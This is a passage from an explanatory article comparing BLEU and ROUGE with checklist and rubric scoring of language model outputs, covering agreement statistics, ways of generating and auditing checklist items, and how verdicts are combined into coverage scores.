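# Rubric and checklist scoring of language model outputs, compared with human judgement and with BLEU and ROUGE

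## What overlap metrics and checklist scores measure

Checklist scoring is a way of grading text written by language models. A grader splits the quality of a text into separate questions, answers each one, and reports the share that the text satisfies. Researchers use it alongside or instead of older metrics that count the words a text shares with a reference answer. The best known of these are BLEU and ROUGE.

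Overlap metrics and checklist scores are both substitutes for a human reader. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown) starts from the premise that summaries of a document can differ in content and be equally good, so no answer key can cover every acceptable summary. A person can grade each text, but slowly. The data set of code review comments used to test the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (Hong and Baik, 2025) has 16,780 test cases. At a minute each, a reader would need about 280 hours to grade them all once, and developers want a new pass whenever they change the model. Harder material takes longer. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert needed about 20 minutes to apply a 21-question checklist to one scientific article.

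Many published comparisons between automatic scores and human judgement used models that newer ones have replaced. Their results are still evidence about the scores, because they test whether a score tracks human opinion of a text, whatever produced it. However, a score that separates bad text from good may fail to separate good text from better.

### Counting shared words

An overlap metric compares the text under evaluation, called the candidate, with a reference text, which is a model answer usually written by a person. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. Researchers soon applied both to other tasks. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen code-generation projects, ten of which reported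 BLEU scores.

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Suppose the reference is a programmer's code review comment, "close the file if parsing fails", and candidate A is "close the file if parsing succeeds". Five of the candidate's six words occur in the reference, as do four of its five word pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four words. These fractions are the candidate's n-gram precisions.

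Plain precision is easy to cheat. A candidate that consisted of the word "the" six times would have a perfect single-word precision, since every one of its words occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which leaves this candidate with 1/6. For each length *n*,

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\right)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

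where *g* runs over the different n-grams in the candidate. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the candidate. The penalty lowers the scores of short candidates because precision doesn't measure what a candidate leaves out. The fragment "close the file if" has four perfect precisions, but it is two words shorter than the reference, so the penalty lowers its score to 0.61. Candidate A is as long as the reference, so its penalty is 1. Its precisions multiply to 1/3, and its BLEU score is the fourth root of that, 0.76. Papers often multiply BLEU by 100 and would report this as 76.

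ROUGE is a set of related measures. The one that recurs most in work on code and comments is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives a recall *R*, dividing it by the length of the candidate gives a precision *P*, and the score combines the two:

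$$R = \frac{LCS}{r}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{c}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. With β = 1, as in the study by Evtikhiev and colleagues, the result is the ordinary F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. Candidate A shares a subsequence of five words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and ROUGE-L is 0.83.

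This measure is only partly sensitive to word order. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, Evtikhiev and colleagues compute a score of 0.75 for "police kill the gunman" and 0.5 for "the gunman killed police", even though the second candidate reverses who died.

Candidate A has the same problem. It differs from the reference by one word, so it scores high, but its advice is to close the file in exactly the case that the reviewer was not worried about. Candidate B is "an exception here leaks the handle", which a programmer would read as the reviewer's point in other words. A program holds a handle to each file it has open, and it leaks the handle if an error makes it skip the step that closes the file. B shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 0.17 and its BLEU-4 is zero.

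### Single sentences and whole corpora

That zero has a cause separate from B's vocabulary. BLEU-4 uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, so a candidate with no matching run of four words scores zero however many single words match. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a seven-word reference and a candidate that gets every word right except the fourth. Every run of four words in a seven-word text includes the fourth word, so the candidate scores zero.

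BLEU's designers built it to score whole collections of text. The standard calculation adds up the matches across all the sentences in a test set and divides by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. A test set of a few thousand sentences will almost always contain at least one matching run of four words. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) describes BLEU as a corpus-level metric by definition. Averaging the sentence scores gives a different number. If the test set consisted of candidates A and B, each with the same reference, corpus BLEU would be 0.40 and the average of the two sentence scores would be 0.38.

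Scoring single sentences requires smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven methods, and the choice makes a large difference to a short text's score. Candidate B scores 0.04 with one of the seven, which replaces each zero match count with 0.1. The same comment scores 0.08 with the rule in the official toolkit of the US standards institute NIST, which substitutes 1/2 for the first zero, 1/4 for the next and so on. It scores 0.19 with a method that adds one to the matches and totals for runs of two words or more.

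Research on code comments and summaries has this problem too, because its texts are often a sentence long. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) lists six variants of BLEU used in earlier code summarization papers. Some are smoothed and some are not, and some are computed per sentence and one over the corpus. The paper points out that these variants can give different results for the same summary. BLEU figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper states the variant. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) still recommends averaging sentence scores, partly because an average comes with a standard deviation, unlike a single corpus score.

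BLEU has lasted for practical reasons. Chen and Cherry cite its speed and its ability to work in any language once a program has split the text into words. It is also repeatable, so anyone who runs the same variant on the same two texts gets the same number.

### Questions in place of a reference

A checklist grader would check whether each candidate review states that the file stays open when parsing fails, and would answer no for candidate A and yes for candidate B.

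| Candidate | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | ROUGE-L | Item met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "close the file if parsing succeeds" | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B: "an exception here leaks the handle" | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging one output or one kind of output. Each criterion, written as a question, is an item, and the decision that an output meets or fails it is a verdict. A checklist is a rubric in which every item has a yes-or-no answer. An output's coverage score is the share of items it meets.

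The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use written criteria to make grading more uniform. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade. An analytic rubric grades dimensions such as accuracy and clarity separately. The survey calls a rubric atomic if it consists of minimal yes-or-no propositions, so the grader decides only whether each one is true of the text. Checklists are atomic rubrics. Some rubrics mix these forms. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, accepts yes-or-no criteria, criteria with ordered grades, and criteria whose answers are unordered categories, and rubric authors can give criteria different weights.

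A person can give the verdicts, but this saves little time. In most recent work, a judge model gives them instead. This is a language model that grades another model's output. In *MARCA* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions by searching the web, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It receives the question, the answer and the checklist, then marks each item "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation. The score is the fraction of items the answer satisfies. How the judge handles borderline cases depends on the wording of its instructions. For example, in the prompts that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, an item that contains several criteria counts as met only if the text meets all of them.

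Candidate B's verdict is less certain than the table suggests, because the comment mentions neither a file nor parsing. A judge has to know what a handle is and see from the code that "here" refers to the line where parsing happens. A strict judge without the code could reasonably answer no. Checklist scoring doesn't depend on the wording of a single reference, but each verdict requires a judgement about meaning, which introduces errors that counting words does not.

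The file example is invented, but Hong and Baik print a real one that shows the same thing. A Java function returned an object of the type `ReadOnlyArrayInterface`. The human reviewer objected that it should return `ReadOnlyArray`, and added that the other type is for Java's internal use. One automatic reviewer, which finds similar code and copies the comment someone once made on it, produced a comment identical to the human one except that all three type names referred to dictionaries instead of arrays. A second system generated its own text, "It should return ReadOnlyArray here." Counting words and leaving out punctuation, the copied comment gets a BLEU-4 of 0.32 and a ROUGE-L of 0.77. The shorter comment names the correct type but gets 0.14 and 0.44, and the brevity penalty is the main reason its BLEU is so low. A two-item checklist, with one item for the correct return type and one for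 the warning about internal use, would give the shorter comment 1/2 and the copied one 0. Hong and Baik scored their systems by BLEU and by exact match with the one human comment, so the practice was still current in 2025.

The two kinds of score also change differently when a candidate adds extra material. Suppose a candidate repeats the reference comment word for word and adds "and this loop never ends". Its BLEU-4 falls from 1 to 0.46 because the additional words lower every n-gram precision. The drop is the same whether the remark about the loop is a valuable discovery or a false alarm. A plain coverage score does not change, because the file item is still met and no item concerns the loop. Some checklists therefore include penalties for false statements. Without them, a long text that mentions everything has an advantage.

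### The pyramid method

Grading a text by the share of required content it contains is older than language models. In the early 2000s NIST ran a yearly comparison of summarisation systems, the Document Understanding Conference. For each set of documents, one person's 100-word summary served as the reference, and software split it into units of about a clause. A human judge estimated the percentage of each unit's meaning that the summary being graded expressed, in steps of 20. The summary's score was the average over the units.

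*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) described the problems with this method. Any one of several human summaries could have served as the model, and there was no criterion for choosing among them. The percentages were hard to estimate, and an earlier study had found that judges agreed with their own previous decisions only 82% of the time. Scores were erratic, with some human summaries scoring as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5.

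Their replacement, the pyramid method, begins with several human summaries of the same documents. An annotator finds passages that express the same fact, even in different words, and groups them into a summary content unit. The weight of a unit is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set about the Lockerbie airliner bombing, four writers said that two Libyans were accused of the attack. Three wrote "indicted" and the fourth wrote "accused", and the annotators counted all four as one unit of weight 4. Three writers gave the year of the indictment, 1991, which became a unit of weight 3. Few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight.

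To score a new summary, the annotator adds up the weights of the units it contains, with zero for any fact that is not in the pyramid, and divides by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach:

$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i \cdot D_i}{\text{Max}}$$

where $D_i$ is the number of units of weight *i* in the summary and *n* is the number of human summaries behind the pyramid. Take a pyramid with two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible summary with four units has both of the former and any two of the latter, for a total of 14, and there are six equally good ways to write it. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one fact that no human writer mentioned has a total of 10, and scores 0.71.

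Wording doesn't affect this calculation or a checklist score, and the weights here come from what writers included, not from anyone's opinion about importance. Unlike a checklist's, the denominator depends on the number of units in the summary being scored, so a summary that conveyed only one fact of top weight would score a perfect 1. This caused little trouble with summaries of about 100 words. A modern coverage score divides by the whole list of items, so any omission lowers the score.

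In the same paper, Nenkova and Passonneau tested how much a ranking depends on the choice of reference summaries. They collected ten human summaries for each of three document sets and took the ranking from a pyramid of nine summaries as their standard. They then ranked five summaries at a time with smaller pyramids. Rankings from pyramids built on a single summary agreed poorly with the standard, with an average rank correlation of 0.41 (1 means identical order). The average rose to 0.65 with two summaries and 0.87 with four. Three document sets is a small sample, but the improvement with more summaries is relevant to any score that uses only one reference, as BLEU studies commonly do.

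They also ranked the summaries by single-word overlap, the approach ROUGE developed from, leaving out common words such as "the". Its average correlation with the nine-summary pyramid was 0.12 with one reference text and never exceeded 0.35 with more, far below the 0.85 needed for statistical significance with five summaries. Adding references helped word overlap much less than it helped the pyramid. The comparison somewhat favours the pyramid method because the standard was also a pyramid. It shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which is closer to a reader's opinion.

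Pyramids never became routine, because annotating the summaries by hand was laborious. Nenkova and Passonneau named automation as the next step.

### Measuring agreement with people

To find out whether a judge model's verdicts are trustworthy, researchers compare them with people's judgements of the same texts. They use several statistics for this comparison, and the same verdicts can look good under one and worthless under another.

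Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person reach the same verdict. It can be high even for a useless judge when most of the person's verdicts are the same. If people mark 80 of 100 items as met, a judge that always returns "met", regardless of the text, agrees with them on 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of "met" and "not met",

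$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge that always returns "met" has an observed agreement of 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 for "met" plus 0.2 × 0 for "not met", which is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Macro-F1 also exposes this fault. It computes an F-score for each of the two verdicts, combining how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's true cases it finds. It then averages the two scores equally, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. The table compares the constant judge with one that reads the text, on the same 100 items.

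| Judge | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "met" for every item | 80% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Matches people on 74 of the 80 met items and 14 of the 20 unmet | 88% | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A useless judge and a fairly good one can differ by only eight points in percent agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, human graders and a judge model each marked 3,313 list entries as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 92.8% of the entries, with a kappa of 0.793, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65%.

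Kappa also has a drawback, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when nearly every item is met and chance agreement is already high. If the judge and a person each mark 95 of 100 items as met but differ on six, they agree on 94% of items, yet kappa is only 0.37. Kappas from two data sets are therefore hard to compare unless the share of met items is similar.

Some rubrics use grades, say from 1 to 5, and there a near miss should cost less than a wide one. Quadratic weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost equal to the squared distance between the two grades, and compares the total cost with what chance would produce:

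$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of texts to which the first rater gave grade *i* and the second gave grade *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. The formula weights a disagreement between grades 5 and 1 sixteen times as heavily as one between 5 and 4. With only two grades, it reduces to ordinary kappa.

The usual choice for scores on a continuous scale, such as coverage, is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the same texts and runs from -1 to 1. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version compares the texts in pairs. In the form Chen and Cherry use, it is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the sum of the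 two numbers.

A rank correlation does not detect that a judge is uniformly harsh. If people give three responses coverage scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the judge gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the order is identical and the correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation can detect the difference. It estimates how much of the variation in all the scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between the raters and random error. It is 0.67 for these three responses in the form that measures whether raters give the same values, but 1 in another form that ignores constant offsets. Readers can't tell which form a paper used unless the paper names it. A constant offset does not affect which of two models scores higher, but it can change which answers pass a rule such as "accept any answer above 0.7".

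Agreement also depends on the level of comparison. Item-level agreement compares single verdicts, response-level agreement compares the scores of single outputs, and system-level agreement compares the rankings of whole systems by average score. Agreement usually rises from the item level to the system level because errors cancel out. For example, if a judge wrongly passes one item out of ten and wrongly fails another, its item-level agreement on that response is 80%, but its coverage score is exactly right.

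Van der Kuil and colleagues compared people and models on both single checklist items and article totals. Their 21-item checklist covers how well scientific articles report a certain kind of statistical analysis, and an article's total is its number of yes answers. They measured agreement on each item by percent agreement and kappa, and compared the order of the articles by Spearman's correlation of the totals. When they limited the analysis to items with high agreement, the models' totals often ranked the articles in the same order as the human totals, even though the models still got individual items wrong. In the *ListQA* data, kappa was 0.793 for single entries, and the Spearman correlation between judge and human scores for whole answers was 0.956.

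Overlap metrics also agree with human judgement more closely on whole systems than on single outputs, and the difference is larger than for checklist scores. In Chen and Cherry's data on translation into English, unsmoothed BLEU had a Kendall correlation of 0.165 with human preferences between translations of single sentences, and a Spearman correlation of 0.887 with the human ranking of whole systems. The two coefficients have different scales, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. *deltaBLEU* (2015) describes the pattern as general, and its experiments score responses in batches of 100 for that reason. BLEU can therefore correlate well with human rankings of systems and still be nearly useless for judging a particular comment.

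System-level figures also tend to rest on few data points. Evtikhiev and colleagues had five models, or ten pairs to compare, on one of their two data sets. To get enough comparisons for a statistical test, they had to build artificial models by replacing some of a real model's outputs with ones that people had rated better or worse.

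## How checklist items are written

Agreement statistics compare verdicts on items that already exist. A judge model could match people on every item and still rank two responses wrongly, because a fault that no item covers doesn't lower the score. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,147 pairs of responses with expert-written checklists, includes an example. A user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without stating an interest rate. One response asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated a total. The experts' checklist required a response to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess, so the first response won. A model-written checklist tested the arithmetic instead, so the response that assumed 3% passed and the one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number.

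### Experts writing for one task

For *RubricBench*, two annotators independently wrote items for each instruction. They did not see the responses, so they could not tailor an item to the one they preferred. Each list has between two and ten yes-or-no items, and most have four to six. Some items cover requirements the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, kept the points on which the annotators agreed, and removed contradictions and overlaps. This makes the items easy to defend, but it can discard a good point that only one annotator thought of.

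Specialised tasks need longer lists. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics generated automatically by the system *Rubricon* with expert rubrics from four data sets. The expert rubrics averaged 7 items for consumer questions about subjects such as shopping and food, 15 for health, 17 for finance and law, and 31 for professional tasks in finance, consulting and physics. (The last three averages exclude rubrics with fewer than ten items.) Producing such data sets can take hundreds of physicians or bankers, and the items still vary in quality. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded a set of chemistry tasks because its expert items were vague or applied inconsistent rules about numerical precision.

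### Questions generated from the instruction

Jonathan Cook and four colleagues described an early automatic alternative, TICK, in *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024). TICK has a language model write the checklist from the instruction. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues reprint the prompt in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025). The model must first analyse the instruction, then write yes-or-no questions for which "yes" means success. The questions should cover everything directly relevant and nothing marginal, avoid vague wording, and reuse the instruction's phrases where possible. They may also cover sensible expectations that the instruction leaves unstated. The list should usually have two to eight questions.

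Furuhashi and colleagues used this prompt with GPT-4o as one of six ways to generate checklists. The lists averaged 4.9 items for one data set and 5.3 for another, and the longest had ten, which exceeded the limit.

According to Furuhashi and colleagues, Cook's team found that generated checklists improve a judge's correlation with human ratings. Zhou and Tan (2026) report a consistent result from a rerun with newer models in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that implements ten published checklist methods. GPT-5 mini wrote TICK checklists for 100 pairs of responses, and GPT-5 applied them. The response that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15.

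TICK did much worse on *RubricBench*. It picked the preferred response in 45% of pairs with GPT-4o mini and 50% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confidently worded, so these figures understate how well TICK would do on ordinary text.

Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the lists were the main problem. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 54.6% of pairs with items it had written itself and in 82.9% with the experts' items. Human graders could not make up for a poor list either. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with the experts' items but only 61% with items from Google's Gemini. More computation did not help much, as the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% even when it could draw on more generated rubrics.

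Later methods give the model more than the instruction. Zhou and Tan describe a group of methods that generate responses of varying quality, then derive items from the differences between good and bad ones. Others start from reviewers' feedback, from recordings of people thinking aloud as they evaluate texts, or from quality dimensions that experts have defined, as CheckEval does. For code review, Sphinx derives items from code differences. Some methods also edit the list, for example by merging duplicates or testing whether a model can apply each item.

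*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) uses a checklist prompt for tasks with many good answers. The prompt tells the model to name three to five key factors before writing any questions. The factors must be broad enough to fit varied good responses, and the checklist can have at most five questions.

### Retrieving rubrics for similar questions

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) supplies domain knowledge by retrieval. For a new health question, the system searches a collection of questions that already have physician-written rubrics and puts the 20 most similar ones, with their rubrics, into the prompt. A fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, then writes a rubric for the new question.

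In one test question, a person in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do about complications. The physicians wrote 14 items, including one that credits advice to raise the hips and leave the cord alone if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. Another penalises suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour could not perform on herself. Without examples, the model wrote 10 mostly general items about danger signs and transfer to a hospital. With retrieved examples, it wrote 12, including practical steps to prepare for the journey. Neither generated list has an item on what to do about the cord, so a response with dangerous advice about it might lose no points.

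A more basic fault in the list written without examples is that five of its ten items describe good behaviour but carry negative points, which are meant for mistakes. "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", for example, is worth -2. A response's score is the sum of the points for every item it satisfies, divided by the total of the positive points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to -17, so a response that did everything right would score zero.

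This error may be common. Across 300 health questions, physician-written responses scored an average of -0.035 under rubrics generated without examples and 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Giving the model randomly chosen examples was enough to raise the first average to 0.397, probably because they showed it how the points work.

Retrieving similar examples helped slightly more than choosing examples at random. Dhole and Agichtein scored one response to each question with both the generated rubric and the physicians' rubric. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with retrieved ones. It reached 0.55 when they also switched off the model's intermediate reasoning.

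Tkachenko and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 expert rubrics from other tasks as examples and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks differed too much, or that their long instructions on writing items already covered what the examples would have shown. Retrieval may therefore be most useful for small models with short prompts.

### Learning criteria from experts' comments

Experts often cannot list the standards they apply, but they may have left years of comments on other people's drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the standards from those comments. A model reads a set of drafts, the passages that reviewers marked and their comments, then proposes a rubric. Each criterion includes examples and states when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, and where it stops and a neighbouring criterion begins.

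The system tests the rubric by using it to predict comments. A model receives a draft, a marked passage and the rubric, then writes a predicted comment and records which criteria it used. A judge model rates how closely the prediction matches the real comment, from 0 to 10. Another model call then revises the rubric based on the mismatches, such as by splitting a criterion that is too broad or adding a missing one. After ten rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate set of drafts.

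The rubric for a collection of research proposals grew from five criteria to nine when it was revised. The first version covered missing citations and vague research questions. The new criteria included one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for praise.

Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after revision, so most of the gain came from having a rubric at all. Only two of the tasks used real reviewers' comments. For the other seven, the team had a model write the drafts and based the comments on existing rubrics, which makes the standards easier to recover. The gains on real comments were smaller, from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The gain for research proposals is less than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric. The method also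 cannot learn a standard that the reviewers never mentioned.

### What makes an item usable

The judge in *Rubricon* sees one response and one item at a time, without the original task. The paper's guide to writing items therefore requires each item to be clear, test one requirement, contain everything the judge needs, and make no reference to other items.

Suppose that a checklist for the code review comment about the unclosed file contained this item: "Does the comment explain the bug above and fix it properly?" A judge cannot tell which bug is meant or what counts as proper. A comment that explains the bug but offers no fix would get the same verdict as one that does neither. The repair is to write two items:

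- "Does the comment state that the file stays open when parsing fails?"
- "Does the comment propose a change that closes the file even when parsing fails?"

The second item does not name a particular command, because a programmer could solve the problem in several ways and all of them should pass.

Checklist items can be split too finely. Under the guidelines in *IF-RewardBench* (2026) for people who correct checklists, an item should hold a single constraint but still make sense on its own. Tkachenko and colleagues allow a latitude and a longitude to share an item because neither is much use alone.

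An item should also include the answer. For the 2021 film *Dune: Part One*, "Mentions the male lead actor" is a poor item because the judge has to know who that was. A better item names Timothée Chalamet. Including the answer matters most in specialised fields, where a judge's knowledge is least reliable.

A harder requirement is that an item should fail only responses that lack what it checks for. *Rubricon* has the model try to construct a correct response that would fail the item and an incorrect one that would pass. If it can, it should drop the item, rewrite it or reduce its weight. Zhang and colleagues found a generated checklist that would have failed the first half of this test. The user asked for Java code to translate database queries, and the checklist required a specific software library the user had never mentioned.

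Conditional items can go wrong in the same way. One item in *Rubricon* was roughly "if the response mentions that lidocaine is an essential medicine, it does so correctly". The judge failed a response that did not mention this.

Prohibitions have the opposite weakness, because an empty answer satisfies an item such as "does not fabricate data". A better item would check that the response calculates the result from the figures in the prompt. *Rubricon* instructs a model to find such prohibitions, except those that are necessary for safety or are the only sensible way to test for a common mistake, and then deletes the ones it finds.

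### Checking a list for gaps

A list of well-written items can still be too short. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash two randomly chosen expert items per pair of responses, it picked the preferred response 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it had up to eight items.

The simplest check is to compare the generated list with an expert list, if one exists. Dhole and Agichtein define three rates for this comparison. Let $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be the expert items and $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_n$ the generated ones. The function $s$ gives the similarity of two items from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

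$$\text{Missed@}\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j}\, s(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\right]$$

$$\text{Hallucinations@}\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{i}\, s(\hat c_j,c_i)<\tau\right]$$

$$\text{Redundancy@}\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}\left[s(\hat c_j,\hat c_k)>\tau\right]$$

The first is the share of expert items with no close match in the generated list. The second is the share of generated items that no expert item supports, and the third is the share of pairs of generated items that are too alike. With a threshold of 0.2, the results were:

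| Generated list | Missed | Unsupported | Redundant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 56.4% | 55.7% | 12.6% |
| With retrieved rubrics | 41.2% | 41.6% | 17.0% |

Retrieval reduced omissions and unsupported items but increased repetition. Repetition distorts the score because a response gains or loses credit several times for the same point. The rates also depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the lists with retrieved rubrics missed only 2.4% of expert items. The figures are useful for comparing the two methods, but not for measuring how much a list leaves out.

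*RubricBench* uses a stricter test, in which a model counts two items as a match only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both. By this test, TICK recovered 26.3% of the expert items, and 74.1% of its items matched no expert item. CheckEval recovered the most of the five methods, 53.8%, with lists of about 15 items. The matching model agreed with a person on 79% of 200 sampled decisions, so these figures are approximate too.

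An item without an expert counterpart is not necessarily wrong, even though both papers call it a hallucination. Furuhashi and colleagues manually compared 158 generated items with human-written lists and found no counterpart for 54. Those items often covered considerations that mattered for judging the response but were not stated in the instruction.

In ordinary use there is no expert list to compare with. *Rubricon* therefore includes an audit against the instruction itself. A model breaks the instruction into separate requirements and must quote the words that justify each one. It then marks each requirement as covered, partial or uncovered. To mark one as covered, it has to cite an existing item that would penalise a response for failing that requirement. Finally, it writes new items for the gaps. For an invented request to compare two databases on cost and speed, in a table, for a non-technical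 reader, the audit might look like this:

| Requirement | Closest existing item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare cost and speed | States which database costs less | Partial: speed is missing |
| Use a table | Presents the comparison as a table | Covered |
| Write for a non-technical reader | Is well organised | Uncovered |

The audit cannot reveal requirements that the instruction doesn't state, so *Rubricon* adds two probes. In the first, a model writes the weakest plausible response that still passes every item. A separate reviewer, who sees the task and the response but not the rubric, lists the response's defects, which become new items. The second probe does the same with a response meant to be as good as the rubric can require.

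Tkachenko and colleagues measured the effect of each step by ranking eight models' responses to the same task, once with the generated rubric and once with the experts' rubric. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings across four data sets.

| After this step | Items per rubric | Correlation with expert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
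| Adding items from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Audit against the instruction | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Weakest-response probe | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Best-response probe | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading items | 26.7 | 0.408 |

The audit added less than one item per rubric and left the correlation unchanged, which suggests that the drafts already covered most of what the instructions stated. The weakest-response probe brought the largest gain. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models mostly miss implicit requirements. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428 with about 32 items. Pooling all five drafts gave a lower correlation, 0.402, with 103 items, so length alone is an inefficient way to fill gaps in a rubric.

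The last step deliberately reopens some gaps in the rubric by deleting items. In one task, a user's friend had eaten peanuts and was struggling to breathe. *Rubricon* deleted seven prohibitions from the rubric, including one against telling the user that the friend could safely stay at home. The correlation with the physicians' ranking of the eight responses rose from 0.420 to 0.925. Some of the deleted items did not help distinguish the sample responses, because every response passed them. A later response that said the friend could safely stay at home would no longer lose points directly for saying so, but it would probably fail the remaining item about calling an ambulance immediately.

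## How verdicts become a coverage score

Two reviewers comment on the code that leaves a file open when parsing fails. Review C is "The file stays open when parsing fails. Close it in a `finally` block." Review D is "Use a `with` block in `load_config`, and add a test with malformed input." Both fixes close the file whether or not parsing fails, but only C explains what is wrong. The checklist has four items, each weighted by how much it matters.

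| Item | Weight | Review C | Review D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States that the file stays open when parsing fails | 3 | met | not met |
| 2. Proposes a change that closes the file even when parsing fails | 2 | met | met |
| 3. Names the function that opens the file | 1 | not met | met |
| 4. Asks for a test with input that cannot be parsed | 1 | not met | met |

A grader has to collect these verdicts and then combine them. Choices at either step can change the score.

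### One call per item, one call per text, or a bare count

*Autorubric* sends the judge model a separate request for each item, so review C takes four requests. The standard instructions tell the judge not to let the overall quality of the text influence it. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a reason in one or two sentences, citing the text. Anyone who doubts C's score can find the item responsible and compare the reason with the review. The reason may not show how the judge reached its verdict, since models tend to produce such explanations after the fact.

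The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text colours the rating of every part. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in twelve judge models that graded essays, and the models did not seem more prone to it than people. On two essay sets where models and people rated the same traits, the judges' median halo correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters' values ran from 0.36 to 0.59. In another comparison, the judges showed about as much halo as the more affected human raters.

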